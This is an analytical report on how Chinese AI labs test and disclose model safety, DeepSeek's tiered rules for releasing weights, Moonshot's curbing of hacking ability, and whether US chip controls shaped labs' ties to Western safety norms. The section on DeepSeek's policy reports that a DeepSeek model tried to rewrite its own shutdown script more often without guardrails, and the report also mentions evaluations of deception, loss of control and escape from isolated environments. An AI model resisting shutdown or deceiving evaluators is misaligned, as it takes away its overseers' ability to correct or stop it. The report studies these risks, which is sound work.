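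The draft would also change the options for a lab with few chips. The lab would need permission to publish a new model containing listed technology or to install one in a foreign data centre. It could serve foreigners through an API from China without permission, but that would require chips in China, which it lacks. Chip denial makes it attractive to let foreigners run the model themselves, but the draft would give Beijing more control over that option than over any other.

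## How do Chinese labs test, disclose and restrict their models, and does the shortage explain it?

A developer can correct a dangerous flaw in a model it keeps on its own servers, but not in copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Most leading Chinese labs publish their weights, so what they test before release matters a great deal, but they disclose very little about it. In late 2026 several of them began to limit their models' hacking ability, and DeepSeek wrote rules for withholding its most dangerous models. The chip shortage may have made safety work somewhat harder for these labs, but it does little to explain their limited disclosure and even less to explain the new restrictions.

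Labs run two kinds of safety test. Behavioural tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, whether users can trick it into answering anyway (a "jailbreak") and whether it leaks private data. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, such as break into a computer network or help make a pathogen. The leading Western labs regularly publish results from both in a document called a system card or model card, though there is no widely used standard for what it must contain.

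### Safety results for 31 of 857 releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis published a count of how often Chinese developers disclose safety results. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis counted a result if the developer had tied it to a specific model version and it concerned harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities.

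SemiAnalysis found safety test results for 31 releases, only nine of which had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that 16 releases got their results after launch. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. The table's rows for six and 13 releases were calculated by subtraction from the reported figures.

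| Disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Results after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Results, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| Some safety disclosure, but apparently no result for a specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Even the nine releases with results at launch had little documentation. Only four of the documents described behavioural safety, and three covered cyberattacks or biological risks. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities.

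The count gives every release the same weight, which makes the record look worse than it is. Alibaba alone has published hundreds of models, many of them small, and a model with less than a billion parameters doesn't need a bioweapons test. A company that thoroughly tested two flagships a year and released 50 small variants without testing them would score about 4%. The period also begins in 2021, before Western labs routinely published dangerous-capability results. A count of flagships since 2024 would be more informative. Still, the gap extends beyond minor models, since 93% of the reasoning models in the sample had no published results either.

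SemiAnalysis also counted only Chinese developers, so its figures don't show how far those developers lag behind American ones. It could count only what developers had published, so a lab that tested every model but published none of the results would score zero.

### Tests that the public doesn't see

Chinese companies do some testing, because they need official approval before they can offer a chatbot to the public. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that they must file a safety report, which runs to more than 100 pages and covers the sources of the training data and the company's security measures. They must also supply a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 categories of risk, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination. They test the model on a bank of 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that its answers are acceptable. Companies have made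 more than 6,000 filings, and Alibaba has 67 products and algorithms on the register, compared with DeepSeek's three.

These tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public, and a model could pass all of them while being very good at breaking into networks. The companies send the reports to the regulator and don't have to publish them. According to Antipov, no Chinese rule requires frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a framework that mentions AI systems improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and escaping from isolated environments, but it sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models.

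A government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also tests models, with help from an industry alliance that recruits companies to take part. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT's tests have found high risks but that it has published most of the results without naming the models. SemiAnalysis could not have matched those unnamed results to particular releases.

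DeepSeek may have gone further in private. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology outlet, repeated a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but gave no details of its scope or timing. An anonymous source has also claimed that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before each release without disclosing it. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, published on LessWrong, puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five. That is one person's guess, but scepticism is reasonable when outsiders can't check the claim. DeepSeek could also be running much weaker tests.

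The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Z.ai and DeepSeek each got a D and Alibaba got a D-minus. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C-plus, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta also got Ds. The experts rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as well as neglect.

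### Limits on hacking ability

Some Chinese labs have started to give up part of their models' performance, which is the clearest sign that they take dangerous capabilities seriously. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026 and planned to release with open weights by 4 November. It removed material on cyberattacks and defence from the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming.

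Moonshot measured the effect by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar version that had not had this treatment. Both had to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the untreated version 90.5%, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the score is the share of tasks solved, the treatment doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. It was also better at hacking than its predecessor, so the treatment slowed the growth of this ability but did not reverse it.

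Removing data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because a user who downloads the weights can train refusals away fairly cheaply but has to teach the model any technique it never learned. The method has limits, though, because finding software flaws depends largely on understanding code, a skill Moonshot deliberately kept. Anyone with the weights, enough chips and a collection of hacking examples can also restore some of the missing knowledge.

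Tencent and Alibaba also announced measures to reduce their models' hacking ability, in Tencent's case for Hy4. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reports that both companies wanted to reduce the security risks of releasing open weights.

Z.ai chose to release GLM-5.3 in stages. Staging lets a developer see what early users do with a model and fix problems before it releases the weights, which it cannot undo. It offers less protection against abilities that early users don't discover, and after the last stage, the weights are as hard to control as any other open weights.

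Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This commits it only to staying behind the most capable hacking model in existence, so the permitted level rises whenever a competitor builds a more capable one. DeepSeek based its release policy on a similar comparison.

### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" in the transparency section of its website. The company began by stating that it remained committed to open weights, and used the rest of the document to set out when it would withhold them.

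The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or influencing important decision-makers. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims of its own and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. DeepSeek requires one approval to offer a model through its website and API and another to release the weights for download, so it may offer a model online without publishing the weights.

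DeepSeek tests what each model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The difference between ability and tendency matters most for loss of control. 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) gives the policy's example, in which a model that is able but not inclined to deceive people poses a different problem from one that is both.

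Any model that DeepSeek might publish must be tested without guardrails, because the guardrails aren't included when people download the weights. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script more than three times as often without guardrails.

DeepSeek then compares the model with two moving benchmarks, the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that DeepSeek makes this comparison separately in each risk area, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still get the highest level for cyberattacks.

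| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the usual safety tests |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

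At L2, DeepSeek also has to consider releasing the model in stages. The red lines come from a Chinese risk-management framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and there are five kinds of red line across the four risk areas. To judge how close a model comes to a red line, DeepSeek considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and which of its abilities would help them.

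The rule for L3 is the strictest. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the analysis shows that the remaining risk is below the red line by a sufficient margin and the company has recorded this internally. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro.

An ethics committee of at least seven people oversees all this. It has a chair and two deputies, and its members come from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. Inviting outside experts is optional. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases. But the committee includes product and operations staff, so people with an interest in a launch can still help decide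 whether it goes ahead.

According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the policy applies to models that DeepSeek has not yet released, so it does not cover V4 or the other models already in circulation.

Comparing a new model with existing ones makes sense as a way to judge how much harm its release would add, provided the models are equally easy to use. A criminal who can already download a better hacking model gains little from a slightly worse one that is no easier to run. But a model that was almost as good at hacking as the enormous Kimi K3 and ran on a single gaming graphics card would be useful to far more people, and DeepSeek's rules would still put it in L1.

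The relative standard also weakens as competitors release stronger models. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is better at cyberattacks than any open one, so it is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then publishes something better, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 though it is just as capable. Each lab that follows a rule like this can truthfully say it has added little to the danger, even as open models as a group become steadily more dangerous. The red lines could stop this because they don't depend on what other labs have released, but DeepSeek promises to check models against them only from L2 upwards.

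Outsiders also can't easily verify DeepSeek's decisions. The policy relies on expert judgment, sets no numerical limits and doesn't commit the company to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek does promise that each new model's card will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. If it keeps that promise, its next flagship will be better documented than nearly all the releases in SemiAnalysis's count.

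### The policy disappears

观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the document had gone from DeepSeek's website, and published screenshots of the page from both days. It based its account of the policy on copies that people had saved and posted on social media. By 5 December no explanation had emerged, and nobody had reported that DeepSeek had restored the document. That day, ChinaTechNews described the policy as though it were in force and didn't mention the removal.

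DeepSeek may have posted the document too early, found a mistake in it or run into an objection from officials. It may have disliked the publicity, since many readers took the policy as a sign that the company was abandoning open weights. These are guesses. If the company is correcting an error, the rules may return almost unchanged, but if officials objected, DeepSeek may follow the rules privately or have to wait for the government to issue its own.

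DeepSeek took down only a summary of the policy, so the policy itself may still be in force. But a public promise is useful mainly because people can hold the company to it, and the removal makes that harder. Even before the removal became known, 刘 doubted that companies would keep voluntary safety promises that conflicted with their commercial interests. The card for DeepSeek's next major model should help show whether the company still follows the policy, which sets out what the card must contain.

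### How many chips does safety testing need?

Most safety tests need very little compute, which limits how far the chip shortage can crowd them out. They do compete with training and customer service for the same chips, and a lab with too few chips will cut work that earns no money and whose absence nobody will notice.

Consider an invented but generous set of tests, with 10,000 tasks that the model attempts ten times each, writing 100,000 tokens per attempt.

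10,000 × 10 × 100,000 = 10 billion tokens

At about two operations per active parameter per token, running DeepSeek's V4-Pro through these tests would need

2 × 49 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1 × 10²¹ operations

V4-Pro's main training run took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as the tests would. Even if chips were ten times less efficient at generating text than at training, the tests would use only about a thousandth of the training run's chip time. If V4-Pro trained at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, that would be some 8,000 chip-hours, or $16,000 at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed for its H800s. In the busiest week of November 2026, OpenRouter's customers used 10 billion tokens of V4.1 Flash about every two minutes.

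Some safety work takes far more compute. To find out what a malicious user could do with downloaded weights, a lab should train copies of the model on harmful data and test them as well as the original. Moonshot needed a second version of K3.1 Pro for its comparison, which must have taken a lot of compute unless the two versions shared most of their training. Moonshot did this even though it is one of the labs that have had the most difficulty getting chips.

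Skilled people are probably scarcer than chips for safety testing. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons takes biologists, and a good cyber test takes skilled hackers to design the tasks and check the results. Chip denial may affect testing indirectly, because a lab that is rewriting its software for Huawei's Ascend chips needs many of its best engineers for that. A late training run also puts pressure on everyone to launch quickly. The median delay of 42 days is consistent with labs launching first, then testing or writing up the results when somebody has time.

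But labs with plenty of chips have also released models with late or missing documentation. xAI had one of the largest clusters in the world when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, yet it took about six weeks to publish a model card, which matches the Chinese median. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. These companies were in a hurry or thought the document unnecessary, and Chinese labs may well have had the same reasons.

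### Who discloses, and when

The shortage does not seem to be the main reason Chinese labs disclose little, because the start-ups, which have fewer chips, reportedly disclose more than the richer giants. Z.ai, despite being on the US trade blacklist, produced the document closest to a full assessment of dangerous capabilities, and Moonshot reported the downside of its own restriction to a tenth of a percentage point. Alibaba has more compute than either, but it got a D-minus in the December 2025 index, while Z.ai got a D. That difference is small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the shortage were the main cause.

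The comparison isn't conclusive, because start-ups have other reasons to disclose. They need foreign developers to trust their models, and they release their flagships with open weights, which attracts more questions about safety. Alibaba's hundreds of small models also lower its rate of disclosure per release. A shortage might still be limiting the start-ups' safety work, but if these other pressures outweigh it, the shortage is at most a secondary influence.

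The timing doesn't suggest a larger effect. DeepSeek published its policy about two weeks after it began to ration free chats. Moonshot curbed K3.1 Pro's hacking ability while it was looking for enough chips to train a much larger model. Safety measures became stricter while compute was short, but if the shortage were crowding out safety work, they should have become looser. Well-supplied American companies were becoming more cautious at about the same time, and Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January to work on safeguards. More capable models seem to have worried labs in both countries.

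Chinese policy is a more specific explanation for the cyber measures. Beijing's draft export controls of 16 October would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and would restrict AI tools that search for vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. A lab that hopes to keep publishing weights under these rules has a good reason to make its models worse at hacking. Moonshot announced its restrictions eight days after the draft. It must have begun the work before the draft appeared, since it had to filter the data before training, but it may have known about the rules in advance.

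Experts cited by DIGITIMES say that companies also keep what they find to themselves because officials are wary of AI's risks and disclosure could damage confidence in the market. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, contrasts this with American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. This might help explain DeepSeek's change of behaviour. The company had no outside investors to reassure until 2026, and it published its risk policy within two months of its October funding round.

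Peer reviewers have also had some influence. DeepSeek added a detailed account of R1's safety only when *Nature* published its paper on the model in September 2025, after reviewers had asked for more information. The company had no new surplus of chips that summer, when the US had only just allowed H20 sales to resume.

Labs could disclose some of the missing information without using any compute. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, an item-by-item assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave DeepSeek a score of zero on explaining how it acquired its training data. The company had said only that it used web pages, e-books and data licensed from other firms. Someone could write a fuller answer in a few hours. A lab that withholds this information probably has legal or commercial reasons, and it may have similar reasons for not publishing safety results it already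 has.

### How a shortage could still affect DeepSeek's decisions

Chip denial may reduce testing more by keeping Chinese labs behind than by leaving them too little compute to run tests. A lab that considers its model weaker than those already available sees less need to check it for new dangers, and DeepSeek made this reasoning official with L1. If the controls hold back DeepSeek's models, more of them will qualify for routine release. Routine release is reasonable while the lab is behind, but dangerous if it misjudges a single area such as cyberattacks, where a model can be much stronger than its general scores suggest.

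The shortage also makes the strictest part of the policy harder to follow, because no other company can help serve a model that DeepSeek withholds. DeepSeek therefore has a strong incentive to place a borderline model in L2, or to decide that the margin at L3 is sufficient, and it would make both judgments internally.

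## Have the controls weakened Chinese labs' ties to Western safety norms?

Chip denial may have added to the distance between Chinese labs and foreign safety institutions, but the timing and officials' statements point more to the wider US-China rivalry and Beijing's preference for homegrown rules. Chinese developers rarely sign foreign documents or work directly with foreign safety institutes, but Chinese organisations have turned many of the same ideas into domestic pledges, standards and tests. For example, DeepSeek took the red lines in its release policy from a Chinese framework that borrowed some of its methods from Britain and the United States.

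A lab can sign a safety commitment and ignore it, run safety tests it never promised to run, or send people to conferences without signing or testing anything. Judging its ties to Western safety norms therefore requires separate evidence of what it has signed, whom it talks to and which safety practices it follows.

Chinese labs also had very few ties to Western safety norms in October 2022, when the controls began. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework almost a year later, in September 2023. These frameworks are written policies that link dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and limits on release. Nearly all of the Chinese labs' ties to these norms formed while the controls were in force, so the controls could at most have slowed the growth of those ties, and slower growth is harder to measure than a decline.

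### Promises made in Seoul, Beijing and Shanghai

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had organised. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, saying what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

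Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached others beforehand, so a lack of invitations doesn't explain their absence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* counts three Chinese signatories because MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

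That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. The organiser was the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, the government institute that tests models. The companies promised to fund safety teams, attack their own models to find flaws, secure their data and infrastructure, disclose more and support research on frontier risks.

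Singer found that much of the Chinese text's language is similar to the Seoul text's, and some is identical. The Chinese text adds a line on safety measures for open-source projects, but it gives far less weight to risk thresholds, which are central to the Seoul text. Singer's suggested explanation, which doesn't involve chips, is that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and that red lines would have looked like over-regulation so soon after its crackdown on technology companies.

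The commitments reappeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more on international cooperation and frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from this round. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further pledge on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

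| Date | Commitment | Chinese signatories | Most recent change in chip supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Zhipu, later MiniMax and 01.AI | US ended A800 and H800 sales in late 2023 |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | 17, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | US restricted high-bandwidth memory that month |
| July 2025 | Expanded Chinese commitments | DeepSeek absent | US lifted its ban on the H20 that month |
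| February 2026 | Agent safety commitments | 13 | US began reviewing H200 licences in January |

DeepSeek took part after the rules tightened and stayed away after they loosened, the opposite of what we would expect if anger over chips had driven its choices. But two decisions by one company prove little, and between them DeepSeek had grown from an obscure start-up into a national champion. It has given no public reason for its absence.

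### Who kept the promises

AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and it called compliance elsewhere "patchy". About a dozen of the eventual 20 signatories published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. Mistral had nothing ready, although US controls did not restrict its purchases of Nvidia chips.

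Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. Google and xAI both promised transparency when they signed at Seoul, but in 2025 both published model cards late. When OpenAI revised its framework that April, it said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The big American labs have a better record than the Chinese signatories, but they have kept a lot of discretion over how they apply their commitments.

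The December 2024 promises are harder to check because the signatories were to report to CAICT, not the public. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked them to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025 and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. Judging by how few of their releases come with safety results, most signatories have done little to keep their promise to disclose more.

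Whether a lab signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to what it will do. DeepSeek never signed them, yet it came closer than any other Chinese developer to writing the kind of framework the commitments called for, although it took its policy off its website within about a day.

### What a US listing does to conversations

In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying that its AI research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Eight months earlier, it had been the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. In March the department also listed the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute that brings together many of Beijing's AI researchers and had just helped to found China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes.

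Once an organisation is listed, anyone under American jurisdiction needs a licence to supply it with American goods, software or technology. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, and export law exempts published research. But if an American evaluator wanted to discuss an unpublished test of hacking ability with Zhipu, the test code, or even a detailed explanation of it, might count as technology. AI Frontiers says that the boundaries are unclear for a subject like AI and that a listing is sure to have a chilling effect.

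Something similar happened after the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019. The IEEE, an engineering society, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Careful lawyers usually advise against meetings whose legality is unclear, and few safety researchers can readily get a government department to confirm that a meeting is allowed.

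This chill comes from the blacklist, though, not from the chip limits, which don't restrict what American and Chinese researchers may discuss. The limits already applied to Zhipu before it was listed, so the main AI chip it lost through the listing was the H20, which other Chinese companies could still buy at the time. The US could have listed Zhipu for its alleged military ties even if it had not limited chip sales to China.

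Zhipu also did not turn away from Western practice after its listing, as its staged release and safety assessment of GLM-5.3 showed. According to an article from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng have both publicly stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. If listings pushed labs away from these norms, the effect should be clearest at Zhipu. Zhipu may still have lost contacts that would have helped it do better, but there would be no record of meetings that never took place.

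### The suspicion that safety means containment

American officials justify chip denial partly as protection against dangerous uses of AI in China. A Chinese lab that publishes evidence of its model's hacking ability may therefore give them a reason to tighten the controls. A lab that promises to stop at a risk threshold may expect its American rivals to pull ahead while it waits. Labs that reason this way would see both chip denial and safety norms as ways to keep China behind, and would think it sensible to avoid both.

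Some Americans link AI safety to competition with China. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on safety, and that only narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls will change its mind.

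Anthropic, which is better known for safety work than most labs, also argues for chip denial. In a report published on 14 May 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing, it called advanced chips essential for training frontier models and warned that Chinese labs could exploit loopholes in the controls. An account of the summit from Fudan University in Shanghai mentions the report right after a bill in Congress to restrict chipmaking tools further. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that American safety advocates and China hawks want the same thing.

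Chinese officials object strongly to the chip rules, but on grounds of trade and development. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of overstretching the concept of national security (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In these statements, neither Guo nor the commerce ministry threatened to reduce cooperation on AI safety.

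Two days later, Xi urged the United States to coordinate with China on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing is willing to break off safety talks in protest, as it did in July 2024 when it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. It announced no such suspension after the chip rule.

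No Chinese official or lab employee seems to have publicly given the chip rules as a reason for refusing a safety commitment or avoiding a foreign institute. This isn't conclusive, since a lab that distrusts Western institutes has no need to say so. But Liang has blamed the chip embargo for DeepSeek's difficulties more than once, and he could easily have added this complaint.

An essay from a research centre within the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, comes closest to the containment argument. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay lists developing more slowly than other countries as one of AI's national security risks. Anyone who accepts that will see chip denial itself as a danger. But the essay also rejects the approach of developing first and governing later, and it recommends international cooperation.

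### China's own safety institute

In February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, a group of Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

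The association mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, doesn't appear to test models itself (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Several of its members do test models. In 2025 the association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own.

None of the founding members that Concordia AI lists is a commercial developer. The people who meet foreign safety experts on China's behalf therefore come from Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory rather than from DeepSeek or Alibaba. American labs, by contrast, deal directly with their government's evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluate their advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap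 for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Foreign institutes can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but doing so doesn't reveal how the lab trained it or what the lab found in its own tests.

China was also absent from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States and its partners launched in November 2024. China had no such institute then, and its rivalry with the United States would have made an invitation unlikely even if it had.

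Since then the US government has moved away from the norms that the summits promoted. At the Paris summit, China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute, now called CAISI, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told the institute to pause publishing its evaluations. The United States also called a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, which has two Chinese members, "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence". A Chinese lab that had kept the same policy since 2024 would now be further from the US government's position on some of these questions, though not necessarily from Anthropic's or the British institute's.

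Singer and colleagues name three obstacles to contact between CnAISDA and the United States: uncertainty about the American institute's future, the Trump administration's preference for opportunity over safety, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. They do not list chip rules. Chip denial surely contributes to the hawkish attitudes, but so do Taiwan, espionage and trade.

### Western methods in Chinese frameworks

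At the July 2025 conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the framework that DeepSeek later used. It sets yellow lines, which serve as early warnings that a model needs stronger safeguards, and red lines, which mark a level of risk that nobody should accept. The framework supplies much of what the December 2024 commitments lacked.

The laboratory also published test results produced with Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Chinese work had moved closer to British and American evaluations in both the risks it studied and its methods. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to whether models could deceive strategically or help with biological and chemical weapons.

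Ideas also spread through published research, which neither the chip rules nor the Entity List prevents Chinese researchers from reading. In January 2025, researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy published a method in which a weak model learns to supervise a stronger one by following debates between two strong models. OpenAI had made this kind of supervision a well-known research problem just over a year earlier.

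The government's main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the standards committee. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reported that the first version, released in September 2024, already covered frontier risks. Version 2.0 followed a year later, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as non-binding but a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. Version 3.0, which includes warnings about self-improving and deceptive systems, came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

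TC260 set up an AI safety working group in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. If they did, a lab could use a test result from Shanghai in London, which would tie it to foreign norms more firmly than any pledge has so far. CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks.

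It is unclear how seriously Chinese authorities take the worst AI risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that one large state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

China's habit of recasting foreign ideas as its own is hard to attribute to the chip controls. In October 2023, Beijing announced a Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risk. Singer explains that policy ideas last longer in China when supporters can trace them to Chinese origins. In 2019 and 2020, before the first chip controls, the AI Industry Alliance was drafting voluntary pledges that later shaped the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

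### Talks in the middle of a chip dispute

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China treated them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a matter of national security and risk management, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society says this was mainly because it was staffed by generalists, who lacked the technical knowledge to assess frontier models and the authority to regulate them.

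Both governments returned to the subject in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. One reason was that AI models had become more capable. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Beijing announced the new dialogue as an outcome of the summit, but Washington did not issue a matching statement at first.

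China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected them to exchange testing methods as well.

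Washington announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting still went ahead, and Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI, and that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. This suggests that chip denial alone is not enough to end safety talks, but Bessent wanted to present the trip as a success, and the agreement does not cover how labs test their models.

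The talks have produced few practical results. Just before the summit, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the separate November session took place. The talks do not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

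Asia Society doubts that either the US or Chinese government could carry out a detailed agreement soon. In both countries, the people who know how to evaluate models have little power over developers, and the agencies with power lack that knowledge. This would remain a problem even if the US lifted its chip controls.

### Chips or the wider rivalry

Chinese labs seem to be engaging with safety norms through Chinese bodies more than retreating from them. Chinese companies have signed more pledges since 2024, and Chinese evaluators have begun to test for more of the dangers that worry Western evaluators. But this engagement is harder for outsiders to check. The Seoul commitments called for public frameworks, whereas companies report to CAICT in private, so people abroad may be unable to tell when a lab is following a good Chinese standard.

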